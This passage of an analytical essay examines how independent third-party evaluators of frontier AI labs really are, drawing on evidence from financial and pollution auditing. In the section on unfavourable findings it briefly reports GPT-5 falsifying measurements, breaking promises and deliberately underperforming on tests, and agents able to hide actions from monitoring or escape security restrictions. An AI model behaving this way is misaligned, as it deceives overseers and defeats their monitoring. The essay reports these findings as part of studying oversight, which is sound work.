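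For example, suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in August. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs. Without access to the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not report that the monitor had been off.

The rule has some advantages. Employees can be wrong about systems they don't run, and a formal statement makes the company answerable if the information later proves false. Financial auditors also ask managers to confirm important facts in writing. But a financial auditor who doubts a manager's answer can normally check the bank records, whereas Apollo may lack access to equivalent records. If OpenAI refused to confirm a claim, the refusal would also be hard to interpret, because the claim might be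 false, secret or damaging.

### What gets removed before publication

Apollo can publish conclusions that OpenAI dislikes, but OpenAI can ask it to remove the confidential evidence behind them. For example, Apollo might report that a training method had taught a model to conceal errors, but be unable to show the method or the transcripts. If OpenAI publicly disputed the finding, outsiders would have to decide whom to trust.

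Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one. The second exception matters because Apollo's case for embedded evaluation rests partly on the danger from unreleased models. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes about access or redactions there. This is better than leaving every dispute to the managers whose work Transluce is reviewing, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

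Developers also had a good deal of control over earlier reviews. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared internal models and confidential information with METR. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose in the public one.

In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring system. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future. The November terms improve on the pilot's because Apollo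 and Transluce can both say publicly when restrictions have affected their conclusions.

### The October dispute over publication

The companies had seemed to promise more than this in September. Amodei spoke of publication without editorial control, and OpenAI later said assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of those people said that by 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

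Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said it had made clear, in current talks with evaluators it had worked with before, that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

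These replies resolve only part of the disagreement. Anthropic's answer means that it can veto reports by new evaluators, which have the least reputation to protect them. Anthropic has not said publicly whether it treats Faculty as new. If it does, it would be both paying for Faculty's reports and approving them. OpenAI's answer depends on how broadly it defines confidential information. A contract seen by Reuters barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, and someone familiar with past dealings said that the information laboratories consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

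The companies also worried that embedded staff might carry secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Such a ban could weaken the protection that DeAngelo saw in having many clients. If it covered whole organisations, each would depend on one developer at a time for its embedded work, but if it covered only individual researchers, METR could still send different people to different companies, provided it had enough staff.

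### Being invited back

None of the published terms guarantees an evaluator another assessment. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their six-week pilot with a broader one in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will be negotiating access for the second pilot while it writes its report on the first.

METR and Redwood have described a related pressure on their work. After the Hugging Face review, they said they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing important to their conclusions had been removed except redacted non-public information. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

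That is unusually direct evidence of dependence, and it comes from evaluators who took no fee. Their reasoning may have been right, since the public might have learned less if a harsher tone had persuaded every developer to investigate its next incident alone. But the same reasoning applies to every report, and developers benefit from it without having to threaten anyone. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

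The inequality for client-pays auditors also applies to unpaid evaluators if *F* is redefined as the value they place on future access. A group that believes its work prevents disasters may value that access more than a commercial auditor values a fee.

### Who funds the evaluators

METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, and it accepted no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face review. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was also unpaid, but that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. In August METR announced that donors had committed about $71m over six months, compared with $13.6m in contributions in all of 2024. It can probably survive a dispute with any one developer, though it had fewer than 50 full-time staff.

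Donors to evaluators may have their own interests. Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) maps connections between AI companies, wealthy investors, charities and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. It describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators. Many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the investors had made their money in oil and the evaluators were checking for pollution.

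The comparison is fair as a question about public trust but less useful for predicting which way a report would lean. A donor with shares in Anthropic might gain from a reassuring assessment, while a donor who fears that AI will kill everyone might prefer an alarming one, and the same donor could have both motives. Bak-Coleman's map documents connections but does not identify a finding that a donor changed.

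Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest. It and Anthropic have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1bn in AI safety over five years. An unfavourable report by Faculty could therefore damage a relationship worth much more to Accenture than the evaluation. Andersen was in a similar position because it did other work for Enron. There is no evidence that Accenture has softened any findings, and a large firm with many other clients can also afford to lose one. But evaluators had already said in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess.

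Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works on the models of a competitor, OpenAI. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn, and Goodfire turned the idea down. If Anthropic still owns its stake, it might benefit from a damaging report on OpenAI, or from what Goodfire learns there. The hope of a future sale to OpenAI would instead give Goodfire a reason to favor OpenAI. Neither motive is likely to matter much while Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's engineers debug, but both would matter if the public came to rely on Goodfire's opinion.

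Apollo Research left its non-profit sponsor and announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a legally stated public purpose. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) includes a commitment to help prevent a "race to the bottom" in the quality of evaluations. The commitment is sensible, since competition pushed New York's garages into such a race, but it binds only Apollo.

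### Jobs, marriages and old colleagues

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said that he joined after the investigation had ended. By that account, the investigator's spouse was not on the board during the investigation of OpenAI, though an outsider might still ask when discussions about the seat began.

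People also move between the evaluators. METR's former chief operating officer, who is now on its board, was a founding adviser to Transluce. If OpenAI asks both groups to examine its models, both may give careful opinions, but those opinions are less independent of each other than opinions from two unconnected groups.

The most direct known conflict of interest arose in METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR disclosed that one of the evaluators had been discussing a job with Anthropic. In studies, credit analysts inflated the ratings of companies they were about to join, so this kind of tie should worry people most.

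The direction of any bias is hard to guess here, because evidence that Anthropic's models greatly accelerate research might impress investors before a share offering and alarm people worried about safety. NPR reported that a recent report on this subject, apparently METR's, had caused alarm. The evaluator may not have affected the findings, but METR's disclosure lets readers consider the possibility that they did.

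### What AEF-1 requires

In an open letter on embedded evaluation, signed by more than 200 researchers, the AI Evaluator Forum calls for evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. It also asks developers to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". The Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

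Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AEF-1 standard is full of loopholes. He imagines a man who co-founds an AI company with his sister, then gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluator. The evaluator is funded by a charity run by their father, who is the company's main investor. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this.

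The checklist's wording supports Bak-Coleman on employment. The checklist question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or expects to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. The answer was no for a METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic. Medical and scientific journals generally also ask about recent ties, and one that Bak-Coleman cites covers the previous 48 months.

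AEF-1 also has a broader rule, quoted by Bak-Coleman, that the evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A job offer plainly qualifies. METR did disclose the job talks, so the evaluator's "no" on the checklist did not hide them. The broad rule seems to work less reliably for past jobs. Bak-Coleman points out that a former OpenAI employee worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and that the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job. A specific question about past jobs would have been harder to overlook.

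Bak-Coleman's objection about competitors is also correct about AEF-1's text, but his example is weaker. AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, organisationally or financially, but it doesn't bar that developer's competitors from doing so. OpenAI could therefore in principle control a group that evaluates Anthropic, though AEF-1 would still require the group to disclose any stake that OpenAI held in it. Bak-Coleman's example is Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, but he acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control. He contrasts AEF-1 with the rules for American heart disease guidelines, under which a panel member with ties to a competing drug's maker can join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

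As Bak-Coleman says, AEF-1 can do little about evaluators' hope of being invited back. That criticism applies to almost any disclosure rule, because every evaluator that wants more work has the same conflict, and disclosing it would tell readers nothing new.

He goes further and calls the evaluations "clearly captured". The loopholes and personal ties make capture possible, but they fall well short of Carpenter and Moss's test for proving it. The test in METR's own conflict policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. That bar is lower and perhaps more suitable for an evaluator, and Bak-Coleman thinks many outsiders would have less trust.

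### Too few people without ties

AI companies and safety officials told Axios' Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to judging what models can do. Consulting and defence contractors could do this work instead and employ more people, but they often sell other services to technology companies. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, said that many existing evaluations measure performance and neglect things like how often a model creates security holes in software.

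The shortage of expertise is a good reason not to ban everyone who has ever worked at a laboratory, but it doesn't justify failing to ask evaluators where they have worked in the past four years, because asking excludes no one. A group could also move anyone in job talks with Anthropic from its assessment of Anthropic to work on a different developer, although even METR, with fewer than 50 staff, may find such swaps difficult. Transluce's published terms set no cooling-off period for staff on either side, so those terms would allow OpenAI to offer an evaluator a job soon after the pilot.

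### Unwelcome findings, and no power to stop a release

These groups have published unfavorable findings despite their dependence. In 2025, Apollo Research reported in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* that GPT-5 sometimes submitted false measurements to auditors to avoid regulatory violations, broke explicit promises and deliberately underperformed on tests to avoid losing capabilities. It did so less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. In the 2026 pilot, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape security restrictions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

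These reports are evidence against the idea that evaluators simply tell developers what they want to hear. So is Meinke's public complaint in December, which risked Apollo's relationship with OpenAI less than a month after the pilot was announced. But developers can tolerate many unwelcome findings. A flaw that engineers have already patched can make a company look diligent, and GPT-5's improvement on o3 softened the news about deception. A published evaluation that stopped a major launch would be stronger evidence of independence, but there is no known example.

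No evaluator under these agreements can block a release, even if it concludes that a model is working against its developer. Apollo's four months may also be longer than the time between model releases, so its report could come out when customers are already using the model.

An unfavourable report might still delay a launch by worrying directors, customers or insurers. They would probably worry less about a report that the evaluator had too little access to reach a conclusion. A developer that expects an unfavourable report therefore has a reason to keep the evaluation's scope narrow, even if this draws complaints like Meinke's.

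## What happened when auditor independence rules were tried

AI developers and their evaluators still negotiate the evaluators' independence in each contract. Other industries have had general rules on auditor independence for decades, but hardly anyone has tested those rules against a comparison group. The best test took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists and the state's pollution regulator changed the rules for auditors at about half of a group of factories and kept the existing rules for the rest.

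### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical degrees, no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

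*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that nobody involved had much faith in the audit system. Factories that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some measurements and making up the results. The regulator barely looked at the reports, and factory owners went to court to have the audits abolished for that reason.

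The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly picked 233 of them for a new scheme, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a negotiated fee from the factory.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
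- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

In the inequality *F* > *qL*, the first two changes reduce *F*, because an auditor no longer wins future work by pleasing a factory. Back-checks raise *q*. If an auditor falsified ten readings and each had an independent 20% chance of being measured again, the colleges had a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of repeating at least one.

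The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some of the 240 factories still under the old system, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, but the colleges found that only 41% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' figures.

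Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new scheme cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported legal readings 18 percentage points less often at factories in the new scheme. The scheme therefore changed how auditors behaved, and did not just attract more honest ones.

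About six months after the last audits, factories in the new scheme also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, J-PAL, puts the fall at 28%. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. It shrank by nearly half when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

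The share of pollution readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because the regulator rarely closed a factory or cut off its electricity unless it was far over the limit. Honest reports seem to have mattered most where a factory expected someone to act on them. That is discouraging for AI evaluators, because their reports do not oblige anyone to act.

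### Which of the four changes worked

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every factory in the scheme got all of them. Testing every combination would have split the factories into 16 groups of about 30, which are too small to detect any but very large effects.

The researchers also doubted that any one of the changes would work alone. An auditor who was paid more but not back-checked could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. With back-checks but no random assignment, auditors could still attract customers by being known as lenient. An auditor assigned at random but paid less than the tests cost would have to skip some of them.

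Pay for accuracy began a year into the scheme, so its effect can be partly isolated. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Reported pollution at factories in the scheme had been falling during the first year as the factories cleaned up. When the new pay began, reported pollution there jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to that trend, while it stayed flat at the other factories.

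This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not choose at random who would get it. At about the same time, they also showed auditors how the accuracy formula scored their first-year readings and reassigned them to factories. Auditors may have become more careful simply because they had seen their scores.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the extra cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at about $7,300. They also warned that over a longer period auditors might learn to collude with the people doing the back-checks.

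Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. Software now matches auditors with factories, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the choice, and factories pay a fixed fee. The 80% and 28% figures come from the experiment, which researchers watched closely, so the statewide scheme may perform differently.

### Banning auditors from selling other services

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after Enron and the telephone company WorldCom collapsed. The Act imposed several independence rules on the auditors of American listed companies at about the same time, so it is hard to tell what effect each rule had. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed about 120 studies of the Act and concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but that there was only weak evidence that the Act was the cause. Compliance was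 expensive, especially for small companies, though the cost fell over time.

One rule bans auditors from selling certain other services to companies they audit, including bookkeeping, internal audit and the design of financial computer systems. The worry was that an auditor would be lenient with a client that also bought lucrative consulting from it, as Andersen's did.

Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, tested whether consulting fees had corrupted auditors before the ban. They compared companies that later had to correct their accounts for 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that did not. If the fees had corrupted auditors, the companies with faulty accounts should have paid more of them. The researchers found no significant link for internal audit or computer systems, two of the services Congress banned, but they did find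 one for a miscellaneous category of other services. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditors had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditors learned useful things from the tax work.

Corrected accounts are an imperfect measure, since the worst auditors may leave errors that nobody finds. But later research has also failed to show clearly that selling other services makes audits worse. It has found more consistently that investors trust an audit less when the auditor earns a lot from other work. So there is better evidence that the ban protects independence in appearance than that it protects independence in fact. Similarly, banning evaluators like Accenture's Faculty from having other business with the developers they assess might make their reports more believable, even if it did not change what the reports say.

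### Changing the partner

The Act also requires the partner in charge of an audit, and the partner who reviews it, to leave the audit after five years and stay off it for another five. Previously, they could generally serve for seven years and had to stay off for two. Rotation is meant to keep partners from growing too close to a client, and to bring in someone who will notice things the previous partner had stopped questioning.

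Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) tested this with unusually good data in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act created to supervise auditors, gave them confidential records on 3,333 companies from 2008 to 2014, covering about 2,400 compulsory changes of partner. Leuz was an adviser to the board and Gipper had been a research fellow there, but the board reviewed the paper only for confidential information, not for its results.

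The study found no sign that audits got worse as a partner's five years went on, and little sign that a new partner improved them. It used many measures of quality and a sample large enough to detect quite small changes. The one exception was that companies announced more corrections to past accounts in the two years after a handover, so new partners may have found some old mistakes.

After a rotation, new partners and their teams worked more hours in the first year and charged lower fees, but both changes reversed over the following years. For large clients, audit firms often had the next partner shadow the current one before the handover. This helps the audit run smoothly but probably makes the new partner's view less fresh.

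We can't tell from the study whether the rule is useless, because almost nobody in the sample stayed longer than five years, and that may be short enough to prevent the harm the rule targets. Partners who left early without an ordinary reason, such as retirement, tended to leave audits that had more serious problems. Audit firms may therefore already be replacing some of their weaker partners before the rule requires it.

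### Changing the whole firm

A new partner still works for the same firm and has the same reason to keep the client. Three former chairmen of the SEC urged Congress to make companies change their audit firm from time to time, but the Act did not require it. Since 2016, the European Union has normally required banks, insurers and listed companies to change audit firms after ten years. Member states can extend the limit to 20 years if the company puts the work out to tender, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly.

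Studies of the EU-wide rule are hard to interpret because the EU restricted auditors' other services at the same time and member states chose different limits. Italy has a longer record, having required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975. For much of that time, an auditor could serve up to three three-year terms.

An Italian auditor could hope for reappointment during its first two terms, but not during its third. Mara Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta found in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (2016) that companies' accounts were more cautious in the third term, which they took as a sign of stricter auditing. If they are right, the hope of reappointment had made auditors more lenient. METR and Transluce face the same pressure when they hope a developer will invite them back.

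A new audit firm also lacks the old firm's knowledge of the company. In an earlier study of Italy, Cameran and other colleagues found that new audit firms worked considerably more hours in their first year, and that the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years than later. In the United States, Gipper and colleagues found that PCAOB inspectors were more likely to report faults in the first year after a company switched auditors. American companies choose to switch, often when something is already wrong, so this result is less informative about compulsory changes.

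Term limits also do little if the next auditor is just as eager to please the client. Gujarat's old system required factories to change audit firms after three years, but auditors still falsified more than a quarter of their readings.

### Cooling-off periods and audit committees

Under the Act, an audit firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked on its audit for the firm during the previous year. The rule is meant to stop auditors from going easy on a future employer, and to stop former auditors from using old friendships and knowledge of the audit to hide things.

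Most of the research on this predates the rule, and the findings are mixed. Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams (2004) found more suspicious patterns in the accounts of companies that employed a former partner of their audit firm as a senior officer or director. Marshall Geiger, David North and Brendan O'Connell (2005) found no convincing evidence of extra manipulation at companies that hired finance executives from their auditors. Neither result shows whether waiting a year helps. The credit analysts who inflated the ratings of their future employers give some reason to worry about such moves, but a one-year wait might do little to prevent the problem, because the promise of a job in thirteen months could be nearly as tempting as the promise of one in six months.

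The Act also took the choice of auditor away from a company's managers. A committee of independent directors must now appoint the auditor, set its pay and oversee its work. Joseph Carcello and Terry Neal (2003) found some support for this idea in earlier data. Companies with more independent audit committees were less likely to dismiss an auditor that had warned the company might not survive.

It is less clear how much the formal change altered who decides in practice. Jeffrey Cohen, Ganesh Krishnamoorthy and Arnold Wright (2010) interviewed 30 experienced auditors after the Act came in. Most thought audit committees had become more active and powerful, but many said managers still had a great deal of influence over hiring and dismissing auditors. The committee also works for the company that pays the auditor. The board committees that the White House accord asks AI developers to set up would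 have the same limitation.

### Inspecting the auditors

Before 2002, American accounting firms reviewed each other's work. The PCAOB now inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and smaller firms at least once every three years. Inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and check whether it gathered enough evidence for its opinions, much as the engineering colleges checked readings in Gujarat.

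The board also inspects foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States, but for years some governments refused to let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. These differences didn't exist before inspections began. Countries that admit American inspectors may differ in other ways, so the study is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, but it is the best evidence for any of the Act's rules.

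### The leak at KPMG

According to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*, inspectors found deficiencies in nearly half of the audits they examined in 2013 at KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms. In 2015 the firm recruited Brian Sweet, a supervisor at the PCAOB. The SEC alleged that before leaving the PCAOB, he downloaded confidential material he thought would help him in his new job.

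Cynthia Holder, an inspector, continued to give Sweet information and then joined KPMG herself. Jeffrey Wada, a third employee of the board, was looking for a job at KPMG when he leaked the list of KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect in 2016. The SEC found that Sweet told senior partners where the information came from and that they encouraged him to share it.

After getting the list, KPMG staff reviewed some of the selected audits again and revised the paperwork, even though the firm had already issued its opinions. According to the SEC, the firm's 2016 inspection results improved substantially.

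The board's confidentiality rules failed because they depended on people who wanted to work for the firm they were inspecting. The Act's cooling-off rule also failed, because it covered auditors who joined their clients but not inspectors who joined audit firms. Preventing Sweet's move would have required a separate rule, and even that might not have stopped Wada, who leaked the list while he still worked for the board. This is a version of the problem in Tirole's model, one level up, since the people supervising the auditors also had something to sell.

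The improved results looked like success, so they did not expose the scheme. In early 2017 a KPMG partner learned in advance that inspectors had chosen one of her audits. She reported this, and the firm then told the regulators. According to SEC Actions' *KPMG Pays $50 Million to Settle PCAOB Case with SEC* (2019), the SEC took the firm's reporting into account. The $50m penalty also covered a separate scandal, in which KPMG auditors shared answers to internal training exams, some of them presumably on professional standards. In 2022 the PCAOB fined the firm's former head of auditing $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved (PCAOB, 2022).

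Back-checks only work if the auditor doesn't know in advance which audits will be checked. The colleges that did the back-checks in Gujarat arrived unannounced, but KPMG knew about some of its inspections beforehand and could prepare for them. An AI developer that learned which safeguards a government tester would attack could likewise fix only those.

### A falling deficiency rate and a weaker board

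The PCAOB publishes the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The table combines the PCAOB's figures with those in Thomson Reuters' *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* (2025).

| Inspection year | All inspected firms | Big Four firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
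| 2024 | 39% | 20% |

In 2025 the rate for the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC) fell to 8%. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*.

Such a big fall has made some people suspicious. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) points out that improvement would normally slow as the rate approached zero, but it sped up instead. Even KPMG, the worst of the four at 13%, did better than any of them had the year before.

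The firms may have improved. But the deficiency rate also depends on which audits inspectors choose, and they choose mostly by risk. Suppose that 30% of risky audits are deficient and 4% of ordinary ones. If the share of risky audits in the sample falls from 60% to 15%, the overall rate falls from about 20% to about 8%, even if auditors do nothing differently. Inspectors might also have become more forgiving, although they still found fault with a third of the audits they examined at BDO and Grant Thornton.

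The Center for Audit Quality, the accounting profession's association, makes a different objection in *PCAOB Inspection Reports*. It argues that a deficiency usually means missing evidence and seldom means wrong accounts. By its count, only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. That is a reason not to treat the deficiency rate as a rate of false accounts. But the association represents the firms under inspection, and a company's accounts can be right even when the auditor failed to do the work.

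The fall came during a bad period for the board. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and given its duties to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the plan. That July, the SEC's chairman asked the board's chair, Erica Williams, to resign, and she did. Demetrios Logothetis, a former partner at Ernst & Young, has since taken over. A regulator that has just escaped abolition may be reluctant to make powerful enemies, though these events don't prove that inspectors went easy on anyone.

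The board can still publish unfavorable findings about auditors. In June 2026 its staff reported faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they had inspected in 2025, down from more than 75% a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

### When disclosing a conflict makes advice worse

The least demanding independence rule allows conflicts of interest but requires people to disclose them. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure in some way. Disclosure sounds harmless because readers can ignore whatever doesn't interest them.

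Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can do harm. In their experiment, some volunteers estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each got advice from another volunteer who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. The researchers told some of the estimators how their adviser was paid.

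Advisers who gained from high estimates exaggerated, and they exaggerated more when they knew that the estimator had been warned, suggesting about $24 on average instead of about $20. The estimators allowed for the bias, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so the warning left them worse off.

Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons. An adviser may exaggerate to offset the discount that a warned listener will apply, and may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has had fair warning. The same researchers found support for both in later experiments, some involving house prices (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*). They also found that people discounted biased advice better when they could see unbiased advice next to it.

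Other experiments have had better results. When advisers could turn down a conflict of interest, those who would have had to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and their advice improved. Cain and Banker (2020) argue that many of the favourable studies make the problem unrealistically easy, because the adviser is obviously lying on purpose. Real conflicts often bias people who believe they are being objective, and it is much harder for a listener to guess how much to correct for that bias.

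Professional auditors may well behave better than volunteers guessing the value of coins, because auditors have a licence and reputation to lose. The listeners' difficulty in correcting for a disclosed conflict seems more likely to carry over to AI. When METR disclosed its evaluator's job talks with Anthropic, readers had to guess how far to correct for them. They could have judged the report better by comparing it with one from an evaluator who was not in job talks.

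### Which rules have the best evidence

The table ranks the rules by how good the evidence is that they make audits more honest or accurate.

| Rank | Rule | What it changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random assignment, central payment and back-checks together | Who chooses, who pays and who checks the checker | Randomised experiment with a large effect |
| 2 | Inspection by a public board | Who checks the checker | Better audits among foreign firms open to inspection, but KPMG got round it |
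| 3 | Compulsory change of audit firm | Who chooses, by ruling out reappointment | Stricter final terms in Italy, weaker first years |
| 4 | Audit committees | Who chooses | Less retaliation against auditors, but managers keep influence |
| 5 | Ban on other services | Who pays, and for what | Little sign of better audits, some sign of greater trust |
| 6 | Cooling-off before joining a client | Who may pay the auditor later | Conflicting studies, mostly of the problem and not the rule |
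| 7 | Change of partner | Who checks the previous partner's work | Large study that found little benefit |
| 8 | Disclosure alone | What the auditor must disclose | Experiments in which it sometimes made advice worse |

The table has no row for changing only who pays because nobody has tested that separately on auditors. S&P's bond ratings rose after issuers began paying for them, which is good evidence that who pays matters. But it doesn't show that paying auditors from a central pool would be enough without random assignment and back-checks.

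The rules near the bottom rank low because good studies found little benefit or some harm. The study of partner rotation was much larger than any study of audit committees, and the experiments on disclosure were randomised. A cooling-off period, by contrast, has not been properly tested and might work well.

The top-ranked combination would also be the hardest to apply to AI. Two laboratories measuring the same chimney should get nearly the same number, but two teams trying to break a model's safeguards may get different results because one had a better idea. A back-check that disagreed with the first test would therefore not prove that the first team had been dishonest. Paying evaluators for matching the back-check could also discourage them from trying anything unusual. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors. Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments when auditors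 need a lot of time to learn about a client, which would suit frontier developers better than a new auditor every year.

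## Who chooses and pays the auditor under AI laws and proposals

None of the main AI laws has adopted the combination of rules that worked in Gujarat. The American laws let the developer choose and pay its auditor, but ban some of the ties that might bias the audit.

### Illinois: auditing a developer against its own promises

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois SB 315 goes further than the laws of California and New York because it requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that earned over $500m in the previous year, counting affiliates.

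The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer choose its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's results.

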